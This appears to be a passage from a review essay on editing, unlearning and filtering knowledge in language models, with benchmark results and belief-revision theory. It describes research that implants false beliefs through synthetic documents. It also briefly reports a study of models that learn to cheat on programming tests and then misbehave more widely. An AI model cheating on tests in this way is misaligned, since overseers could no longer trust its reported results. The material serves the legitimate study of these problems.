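| Logical generalization | Frank is now Ben's brother | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | Ben's mother now has Diane's profession | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | The mother of the founder of Ben's company is now Diane | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
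| Relation specificity | Ben's date of birth is the same as before | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

Subject aliasing tests whether the edit also holds under another name for the subject. Editing methods got at least 86.8 percent correct on this in every setting. Preservation tests whether the model still gives a person's existing siblings after an edit adds a new one. Across all the criteria, editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the model and the set of facts.

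Besides failing at logic, the edited models scored low on relation specificity. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model could answer beforehand. A score below 40 percent therefore means that changing one fact about a person made the model get most of the other tested facts about that person wrong.

They also tried leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For edits about well-known subjects, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 57.2 percent on logical generalization with the prompt and 22.0 percent after ROME edited its weights. On relation specificity, it scored 78.0 percent with the prompt and 20.6 percent after ROME. So the model could draw many of the right conclusions from a fact in its prompt, but far fewer when ROME had written the same fact into its weights.

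### Why an edit spreads where it does

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, suggest that an edit reaches a related fact when the model stores the two in similar weights. For each fact they compute a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the probability of the answer. They then compare the gradients for facts $x$ and $y$:

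$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_x,\ \nabla_\theta P_y\big).$$

The more similar the gradients, the more the edit raised the probability of the correct new answer to the related question, with a correlation as high as 0.85. We should expect something like this, because if an edit were one small training step of size $\eta$ toward $x$, it would change the probability of $y$ by about $\eta\,\nabla_\theta P_x \cdot \nabla_\theta P_y$. Real editors are more complicated, and Qin and colleagues don't claim that the correlation is causal.

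How similarly a model stores two statements doesn't always match how they are logically related. After an edit that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a sentence and its negation were very similar, so the edit made the same answer more likely for both. The gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese had almost nothing in common, and an edit in one language seldom carried over to the other.

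*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal activity on two facts at a single layer to predict "ripple effects", the unintended changes an edit makes to the model's output on other facts. Across three models and five editors, overlap in activity was a better predictor than gradient similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the change, compared with 0.31 to 0.69. These correlations may be inflated, because the researchers chose pairs of facts to cover a wide range of changes. Still, the result is what one would expect from the formula for $\Delta k'$, and the affected facts can be about unrelated subjects, such as politics and music.

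### Editors in 2025 and 2026

Newer editing methods make the requested change very reliably but still handle its consequences badly. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed, and lost 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

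Their own method works out the neighboring facts in advance and plans all the changes together. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1 percent on logical generalization and 72.4 percent on relation specificity, compared with 60.5 and 55.7 percent for AlphaEdit. But every editor in this comparison received the neighboring facts along with the edit, so the scores partly measure how well an editor makes several changes at once, rather than how far one change spreads by itself.

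Some apparent spread is the model copying an answer from the text of the edit. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found that the edit already contained the answer to almost half of their RippleEdits questions about facts that should change (1,373 of 2,959). On the remaining questions, a small Llama model was right 9.2 percent of the time before editing and 12.7 percent after MEMIT, the best of the earlier editors. PropMEND raised this to 22.4 percent by training a second network to adjust each edit so that the model could also answer questions about its consequences. Putting the fact in the prompt did no better, probably because the model didn't know enough about the obscure people in many of the questions.

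The researchers therefore wrote new questions that combine invented people with real-world entities. For example, the model learns that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States and has to name the currency of the country where he was born. PropMEND got 64.0 percent of these questions right when its training had covered the same relations and real-world entities, but only 17.7 percent when both were new. A network about twenty times larger, trained on more data, raised the first score to 98.5 percent and left the second at 17.8 percent. When the fact was in the prompt, the model got 51.9 percent right even on questions where both the relations and entities were new. PropMEND seems to have learned to pass on particular kinds of consequences rather than a general ability to update whatever follows from a fact.

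In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on four datasets to see whether edits change what a model treats as true. One edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, but the edited model then tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English" as well. After MEMIT edits on one dataset, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.2 percent of ordinary questions and 69.4 percent of negated ones. The researchers say that all nine methods collapse on every dataset, but this is too strong, because on one dataset Llama gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 percent of the negated questions.

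Their other test is more convincing. They joined each question to its new answer and asked the model whether the resulting statement was true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4 percent of the sentences in one dataset with the new answer, but labeled only 37.3 percent of the completed statements true, a lower rate than guessing would give. The model therefore often produced the new answer without labeling the resulting statement true.

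### Training on documents that presuppose the new fact

Researchers have had more success with synthetic document finetuning. They have another language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the new fact as common knowledge, then train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3.3 70B this way, using 40,000 such documents for each false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

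One of the false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Some tasks depended on this fact without mentioning it in the prompt, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The model usually relied on the false fact and usually kept to it when another model argued against it. A model edited with AlphaEdit often applied one consequence of the fact and missed the rest. When the fact appeared only in the prompt, the model drew the consequences but tended to abandon the fact when challenged.

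Facts that contradict basic knowledge were harder to implant. A model trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, used that law to solve physics problems. The false law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticize a text containing the law, it identified the law as false.

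These experiments show that a changed belief can have far-reaching effects, but they don't show that the model infers those effects on its own. Slocum and colleagues begin by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, including some of its implications, so the training documents may teach some of the consequences directly.

The old belief may also persist in a form that questions don't reveal. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied models that learn to cheat on programming tasks, which often leads them to misbehave in other ways. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that present such cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then described cheating favorably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. When other documents linked cheating to ethical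 views that the model hadn't associated with it before, the new link affected its later behavior. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can add an association but does not easily override one.

The method normally requires a new round of training for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one model to accept any fact that appears in a marked part of its prompt. They used documents about up to ten thousand false facts and placed a statement of the relevant fact before each document. On simple questions about new facts, the original model relied on the fact without citing the prompt in 9 percent of responses, and the trained model did so in 86 percent. Under pressure, the trained model abandoned the false facts more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact. But single-fact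 training weakened a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a river the researchers had made up, and this change doesn't follow from any of the implanted facts.

### What a rational model would change

Scoring any of these methods requires deciding what should change after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing therefore also faces the unsolved philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise their beliefs. New information often leaves several possibilities open. For example, if a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. Similarly, if the moon were made of cheese, it isn't clear whether the Apollo astronauts brought home cheese and called it rock.

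Other consequences are only probable. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should affect how likely it seems to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The size of the change also depends on what else the model has learned.

The same is true of Ben's family. The table keeps everyone else's parents the same, but the edit doesn't require that. If a model still treats Ben and Emma as having the same mother, it could infer that Diane is Emma's mother too. Researchers sometimes settle such questions too quickly. Qin and colleagues expect a model taught that DiCaprio is Syrian to infer that he mainly speaks Arabic, although an American actor who took Syrian citizenship would presumably still mainly speak English. Some answers counted as editing failures may therefore be sensible. Slocum and colleagues avoid part of the problem by including the missing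 details in their description of the imagined world. If gravity follows a different law, for instance, the description can specify whether the Earth's year is still the same length.

Hase and colleagues get a definite standard by building an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. Where a person studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. The researchers trained a small language model on text about this world and compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who revises probabilities exactly as the mathematics requires. To predict an occupation $o$, the reasoner considers every place $u$ where the person might have studied:

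$$P(o) = \sum_u P(o \mid u)\,P(u).$$

As an invented example, suppose an edit makes the reasoner 95 percent sure that a woman studied at a university where 60 percent of students become politicians, and leaves a 5 percent chance that she studied at one where 10 percent do. The probability that she is a politician is then $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.575$.

The language model learned the edited facts perfectly, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit would also change the ideal reasoner's answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation, the model's agreement with the reasoner fell from 97 percent before the edit to 1 percent afterward.

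The standard by which this looks like a complete failure is open to question. The formula predicts a person's occupation from where they studied and leaves out what the training text says about their occupation. Someone who had read many times that a woman was a Hollywood producer wouldn't normally stop believing it just because they learned she went to a different university. So it may have been reasonable for the model to keep some of its old answers.

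### Separate facts or changed answers

One explanation for why an edit fails to change the facts that follow from it is that models store facts separately. The training text may have stated that Helen is Ben's grandmother, so the model never had to infer it from who his mother is. Editing the model to give Ben a different mother would then leave Helen as his grandmother. Separate storage, a kind of atomism, would help a developer who wants to remove one fact and keep its neighbors.

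Models probably do store many consequences separately from the facts that imply them, but facts aren't stored separately in general, since edits disturb too much that they should leave alone. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits, and only about a fifth repeated the old answer. In 45 percent of cases the model gave no definite answer, and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant one. The share of old answers was low partly because the old answer was still correct for some questions, so repeating it wouldn't have counted as an error. Even so, a model with separately stored facts should have repeated its old answers more often. More accurately, facts share storage in ways that often don't match their logical relations.

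The other explanation is that an edit changes the model's answer without changing its belief. Two results support this. In the true-or-false test that Liu and colleagues ran, the model often rejected the same sentence that the edit had taught it to produce. The results with prompts also show that a model can often draw the consequences of a fact once it has the fact in a usable form. For ROME and its successors, this seems the better explanation of most failures. If it is right, those failures reveal little about how closely a model's beliefs are linked, because the edit never gave the model a new belief whose effects could spread.

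Philosophers could still disagree about how to describe the result. Suppose that after an edit, a model says that Diane is Ben's mother but denies that Ben is her child. If inferential role determines content, the model doesn't believe that Diane is his mother. An atomist could say that it does believe this but fails to reason from it. Neither view implies that the model lacks the concept MOTHER, which it may still use correctly when answering questions about other families. An edit's failure to spread to related facts is therefore not evidence for atomism about concepts.

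Suppose a model has learned that Ann is Ben's mother and that Helen, Ann's mother, is his grandmother. If editing the model to change Ben's mother doesn't change his grandmother, then deleting the fact that Ann is his mother will probably also leave Helen as his grandmother, which is a clue to the deleted fact.

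## Whether a removed fact can be inferred from the facts that remain

If a developer deletes the fact that Ann is Ben's mother, a model may still contain the facts that Helen is Ben's maternal grandmother and that Ann is Helen's only daughter. Together, those two facts imply the deleted one. The first alone doesn't, because Helen could have several daughters. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out the logic of such cases decades before anyone tried to remove facts from a language model, and their results set a minimum on what a developer has to remove.

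### What has to go along with a belief

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a rational person's beliefs should change, now called the AGM model. One of the changes it covers is contraction, which means giving up a belief without adopting a new one. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, describes contraction as the way an agent can "unlearn" a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the remaining beliefs must not imply the one given up, unless it is a logical truth, which follows from anything.

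The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson later described the task in terms of kernels. A kernel is a set of beliefs that together imply the target belief, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. To give up the target, a person has to give up at least one belief from every kernel.

Suppose again that the target is the fact that Carl is Ben's father, but that the model now holds four other beliefs:

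- $a$: Ann is Ben's mother.
- $b$: Carl is the father of all Ann's children.
- $c$: Emma is Ben's full sister.
- $d$: Carl is Emma's father.

The target follows from $a$ and $b$ together, and separately from $c$ and $d$ together, so the developer has to delete the target and at least one belief from each pair. Deleting only one from each pair leaves four options: $a$ and $c$, $a$ and $d$, $b$ and $c$, or $b$ and $d$.

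Fewer facts need to be deleted when the derivations of the target share a premise. Suppose that instead of $c$ and $d$, the model stores the fact that Ben is one of Ann's twins. Together with $b$, this also implies that Carl is Ben's father. Both derivations now use $b$, so deleting $b$ along with the target blocks both.

The number of other facts that must be removed with a fact depends on how many separate derivations it has. A fact that the others don't imply can be removed alone. If a fact has ten derivations, each with two premises and no premises in common, at least ten other facts must be removed too, one from each derivation, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to choose the ten.

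Logic requires one of these cuts but gives no reason to prefer any of them. Gärdenfors (1992) illustrates this in *Belief Revision* with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one statement has to go. Giving up the first raises the further choice of whether to keep a weaker claim, such as that all European swans except this one are white.

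Gärdenfors proposes ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", or how useful they are for inquiry and for deciding what to do, and giving up the lowest-ranked first. Laws of nature generally rank above single facts because they explain more. A developer would need a similar ranking of what the model's users can do without, which logic alone cannot determine.

The original AGM model applies to a set of beliefs that already includes everything that follows from it. Many later versions use a belief base, which includes only the beliefs a person holds independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith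 will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to. Similarly, two language models could give identical answers to every question and still need different deletions, depending on which facts each stores and which it infers when asked.

The AGM model also has a disputed condition called recovery, which requires that a person who gives up a belief and then takes it back also regains every belief lost along with it. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then reports that she did have a child, recovery would restore the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter,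 which seems wrong. A developer has another reason to avoid recovery, since a user who mentioned the removed fact would restore everything deleted with it. Contraction of a belief base doesn't have to satisfy this condition.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to language models. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $R$ a set of rules of inference, and $\Omega(K, R)$ everything that follows from the facts by the rules. If an unlearning method aimed at a fact $k$ removes the set of facts $U$, it has *deeply* unlearned $k$ when

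$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R).$$

"Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models" gives the example of removing from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The unlearning is superficial if the model retains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, because together they imply the removed fact. Deep unlearning also removes at least one of those two facts. It is minimal if restoring any deleted fact would make the target derivable again. This is essentially AGM contraction of a belief base, except that the developer can't delete the inference rules.

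To test existing methods, the researchers invented 100 people and wrote 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They trained four models on these facts and wrote 48 rules for inferring one family relationship from others. They then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

They scored each attempt on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal deep unlearning set that the method removed. Since a target usually has several such sets, the score uses whichever set $U^*$ the method came closest to removing:

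$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. A perfect method would score 1 on both measures. The table gives average results for the two larger models. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as an example of a bad answer and limits how far the model drifts from its original behavior.

| Model and method | Recall when accuracy is at least 0.8 | Accuracy when recall is at least 0.8 |
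|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B, NPO | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B, task vector | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, task vector | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Gradient ascent could remove a target fact by itself with little other damage. But no method both removed at least 80% of the facts supporting a target (recall) and kept at least 80% of everything else the model had learned about these people (accuracy). Preventing inference of some targets required deleting more than ten facts. Collateral loss was greatest for family facts. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the Llama models, accuracy was above 0.8 for biographical facts but only about 0.6 for family facts.

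These numbers are weaker evidence of what is possible than they seem. Each method received only the target fact, not the facts that support it, so any supporting facts it removed were removed by accident. A recall of 0.8 also doesn't mean success, because if a method removes only part of a minimal set, the target still follows from the remaining facts unless another accidental deletion blocks the derivation.

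The rules also allow inferences that don't strictly follow. A husband's child may be a stepchild, so the facts about Xavier don't prove that Wyatt is Camila's child. Two of the rules, as printed, count a child's husband or wife as another child. Because of rules like these, the test requires more deletions than strict logic does. Still, a husband's child is usually also his wife's, so the two facts about Xavier are good evidence that Camila is Wyatt's mother.

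### Clues that fall short of proof

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a different paper from the 2026 one with the same main title, allows for evidence that supports a removed fact without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues object that fixed rules miss most of the ways real facts support each other. For example, removing the fact that someone runs a company may leave in the model the facts that the same person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. None of these proves who the chief executive is, but together they make it fairly obvious.

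For each of two models, the researchers used a database of over a million facts, built largely from Wikipedia, to choose 200 target facts that the model knew. They applied five unlearning methods to these targets and then asked the model about the facts surrounding each one. They kept the surrounding facts that the model confirmed with enough confidence and that formed chains of up to three steps between the two things the target fact connects. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts alone supported the target.

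The unlearning score is the average proportional drop in this rating, so 1 means that the judge could no longer infer the target and 0 means that nothing changed. For comparison, the researchers also computed a score from the model's direct knowledge of the target alone. Four of the results were:

| Model and method | Score for the target alone | Score with related facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
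|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SCRUB | 0.96 | 0.66 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.69 | 0.59 | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCRUB | 0.96 | 0.94 | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.29 | 92.9% |

SCRUB trains a model to depart from its original answers on the forget set and match them on the retain set. In the rows for NPO and gradient ascent, the researchers trained a small addition to the weights rather than the weights themselves.

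In most of the 40 runs, counting the related facts lowered the score by at least 20 percent. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little, because the method had barely removed the target. Among the runs that left at least 80 percent of the nearby answers unchanged, the best score with related facts was 0.59. All higher scores came from runs that disturbed much of the surrounding knowledge, as SCRUB did in both models. On Qwen, SCRUB left only 4 percent of the supporting facts in place, so the judge had almost nothing to reason from.

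One removed fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned high confidence to this fact, but it retained the facts that the firm was associated with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the removed fact from these two. The inference is a reasonable guess, but an architecture firm could easily be known for working with a property company without having designed this complex.

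Removal is much harder to define when the remaining facts don't imply the target but make it more probable, because they can do so by any amount. Wei and colleagues found that even facts the model was unsure of helped the judge, so ignoring those facts made unlearning look more effective than it was. They count unlearning as successful when the judge's rating falls to a level that the developer has to choose. If Fodor and Quine are right that in principle any belief can bear on any other, then no fact the model knows is completely irrelevant, and there is no natural point at which to stop deleting.

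The result also depends on the judge's accuracy. On 50 targets, o4-mini's ratings correlated strongly with those of PhD students. When the students gave a lower rating than o4-mini, they had often missed a line of reasoning among 50 to 100 supporting facts, while o4-mini's lower ratings typically came from overlooking a multi-step inference.

### Cutting the chains that lead to a fact

An obvious improvement is to specify which supporting facts the unlearning method should remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* does this for facts about the characters in Harry Potter. Its method questions the model and examines its internal activity to find chains of facts that lead to the target fact. Another model discards the chains that don't support the target. The method then computes a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining chain.

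Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, so the cut tends to delete the facts with the lowest confidence. This is a kind of entrenchment ranking that uses confidence instead of usefulness. Confidence is easy to measure but isn't always a good substitute, because a model may have high confidence in a trivial fact and low confidence in one that people need.

The researchers tested the method on two fairly large models from 2026, Qwen3.5-27B and the base version of Gemma 4 31B. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains. They then removed the targets alone, the targets with every support they had found, or the targets with only the minimum cut. The forgetting score measures how many supporting chains broke, with partial credit if the model merely became less confident. Using NPO with a retain set, they got these results:

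| Model and facts removed | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Score on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 0.56 | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen, targets and all supports | 0.95 | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen, targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.39 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma, targets and all supports | 1.00 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemma, targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

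The result for Qwen is encouraging, since the minimum cut broke most of the chains and changed nearby answers only about 6 percentage points more often than removing the targets alone did. On Gemma, which was harder, removing every support with plain gradient ascent gave a perfect forgetting score, but the model then got nothing right on the reasoning test and changed every nearby answer. A model that damaged can't infer anything, so a forgetting score means little without the scores for reasoning and nearby answers.

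The "nearby answers" exclude the supports themselves, so the table doesn't count the deliberate removal of the harmless facts in the cut as a loss. The forgetting score is flawed in a different way, because it counts accidental damage to the supports as well as intended damage. Using gradient ascent to remove only the targets already gave a score of 0.80 on Qwen, presumably because the method accidentally damaged many of the supports.

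A cut also blocks only the chains that the search finds. In Gemma, the search ended up with 1,376 supporting chains, whereas the researchers found 2,794 by searching facts they had extracted from the books. This may be partly why the cut worked less well in Gemma. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers suggest that the search may have missed more of the chains leading to the additional targets.

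### Forgetting a discovery and making it again

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a known scientific result from a model to test whether the model can discover it. The experimenter would first identify the result's "forget-closure", which includes every statement and paraphrase of it, the intermediate results that lead to it, and longer chains of reasoning that reach it indirectly. The model would then unlearn all of this, keeping only certain permitted axioms and tools. If it could still derive the result, this would be evidence that it can produce knowledge as well as retrieve it.

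Yang suggests starting with cases where a computer can check the answer, such as a moderately difficult theorem or the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm, which efficiently finds a given string of characters in a long text.

The forget-closure can't include everything that implies the result, because the permitted axioms also imply it, and without them the model would have nothing to derive the result from. Yang's test would therefore deliberately leave the removal incomplete by the standard of deep unlearning, since it would remove the short derivations and keep the long one. The experimenter also has to decide which steps are basic enough to keep, and the difficulty of the test depends heavily on that decision.

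Yang's paper proposes an experiment but reports no results. Nobody appears to have run the full version, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler one in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They chose 20 well-known algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained the model to give readable answers to questions about it that revealed nothing about it. They then gave the model programming problems that required a solution about as fast as the forgotten algorithm. The model could run code, and it received feedback after each failed attempt, usually from another copy of itself.

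Nine of the 20 algorithms defeated all three models when they had no hints. The table shows how often Gemma 4 12B succeeded on four algorithms:

| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra (shortest routes in a network) | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| KMP (finding a string in a text) | 0.0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
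| Hierholzer (a route using every link once) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |

Strassen's algorithm is the clearest case. Gemma could usually write the program once it had an explanation of the steps, so it lacked the idea. It failed with Hierholzer's algorithm even when given the steps, which suggests that unlearning had damaged more than its memory of the algorithm. Unlearning some algorithms also hurt Gemma's general ability. After it unlearned how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a way of rearranging text for compression, its score on a mathematics contest fell from 82.2 to 45.6 percent. However, one of the Qwen models also never recovered that algorithm without hints, even though its contest score hardly fell.

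The successes are hard to interpret as well. After unlearning, Gemma's answers still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in about a quarter of the test questions, so it may have recalled the method rather than reinvented it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't guarantee complete removal. When they merely prevented models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points on average. Some knowledge that seems lost may therefore still be in the model but can't be retrieved without its usual cue.

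This experiment suppressed recall of each algorithm but did not try to remove the ideas that support it, so the models kept more relevant knowledge than Yang would allow. They still failed to reconstruct nearly half of the algorithms, even though all of them follow from elementary mathematics and programming. However, the models were small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how many algorithms a much stronger model could reconstruct.

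### From family trees to science

The AGM model assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "clearly an unrealistic idealization". The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the assumption by interpreting the model as a description of what people are committed to believing, whether or not they have drawn those conclusions.

How much this idealization matters for unlearning depends on who does the reasoning. If the concern is that the model itself will produce the removed fact, a developer can ignore derivations that are too hard for the model, at least until someone builds a model from it that reasons better. Wu and colleagues are concerned instead that a person could obtain two harmless facts from the model and combine them. A person could do this even if the model reasons poorly.

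The three studies of removed facts mostly measure the second danger. None of them tested whether the unlearned model could infer the removed fact. Wu and colleagues applied fixed rules, Wei and colleagues used a separate judge, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* checked whether the supporting facts remained. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), however, tested models on multi-step reasoning questions and found that they could still produce removed facts by alternative routes.

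Family trees are also unusually convenient to study because their rules are few and familiar, so a researcher can in principle list every derivation of a fact. Even then, finding the exact best set to delete can take too long, so Wu and colleagues had to approximate it by generating many sets at random. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. Nobody could write a comparable list for a result in biology, where an inference may depend on dozens of assumptions and make its conclusion only probable.

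Scientific premises also differ from those in a family tree. Most facts in a family tree concern one or two people, so the model can lose one without losing much else. Wu and colleagues also treat the rules as fixed. In science, the rules are part of what the model has learned, and a developer could delete one to block a derivation. But a principle that helps imply a dangerous conclusion usually also helps explain many harmless things, and Gärdenfors's ranking would put it among the last beliefs to give up.

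As in the tiger example, a developer can block a derivation without losing much else only if the derivation uses something that little else depends on. An arbitrary detail, such as a name or a date, may not be derivable from other facts at all, in which case a developer can in principle delete it without touching its neighbors.

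## Whether a model works out what was left out of its training data

When a model answers a question about something a developer tried to remove from it, it may have inferred the answer or retained it. Filtering the training data avoids this doubt, because a model can't retain text it was never trained on. If a filtered model still knows something about the missing subject, either the filter missed some of the text or the model inferred it from other text.

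### Leaving out medicine, word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on educational web pages, after removing medical content but not biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because models this small are too weak to be tested on anything dangerous.

Most filters drop whole documents, but Rathi and Radford dropped individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and predicts. Only about 23 percent of the documents had no medical tokens, yet even in documents that a classifier labeled as medical, half the tokens were not medical. A document filter therefore has to let many medical remarks through or discard a lot of harmless text.

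To label the tokens, the researchers used 600 sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 9B that respond to medical content. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated any of the features, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". A small classifier trained to predict these labels differed from them about 11 percent of the time.

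Rathi and Radford then filtered in two ways. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a single marker meaning "hidden" also replaces every medical token, so the tokens never appear in the input.

They measured the effect as a slowdown in learning. Let $L_f(C)$ be the loss on medical articles after training on filtered text with computing power $C$, and let $L_b(C)$ be the loss after training on unfiltered text. If a filtered model used $C_f$, and an unfiltered one would have reached the same loss with only $C_b$, then

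$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f).$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the model trained with token removal predicted medical articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

The exact figure is uncertain because a factor of 7,000 may lie outside the range the researchers measured. In this kind of training, computing power grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the smallest model in the series would have used about 1/900 as much as the largest. A large slowdown can also correspond to a much smaller change in prediction, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for instance, where $C$ is computing power, a slowdown of 7,000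 would mean a loss about 56 percent higher.

The other tests support the same conclusion, though. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. When the models answered health questions in their own words, another model rated the answers of those trained with token filtering correct at most about a tenth as often as the ordinary model's. One filtered model wrote that adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, from bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

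In its answer about colds, the model filled the gap with the everyday sense of "cold", which was still in its training text. A holist would expect this kind of rough substitute, built from the surrounding concepts, but it would not help a patient.

The slowdown also grew with the size of the model. This counts against the reconstruction view, at least for small models. If the models were rebuilding medicine from biology, larger ones should have done it better and the slowdown should have shrunk. But predicting medical articles depends heavily on details such as drug names, which nobody could derive from biology. A test of medical reasoning in a much stronger model might give a different result.

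Even so, a simple classifier reading the filtered models' internal activity could separate medical tokens from others almost as accurately as with ordinary models. The filtered models represented distinctions within medicine less clearly. In the small models trained with token filtering, the classifier was much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models could distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which would also explain why they were easy to teach to refuse medical questions.

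### What happens to the subjects next door

Rathi and Radford write that filtering caused "no noticeable degradation" on the multiple-choice tests of subjects they meant to keep. In the caption to the same results, however, they report that token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, with no effect on other subjects. They give no figure for the drop, which was evidently small, but biology is the subject closest to medicine, the target of the filtering. Stricter filters also raised the model's loss on biology papers, although token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did for the same effect on medicine.

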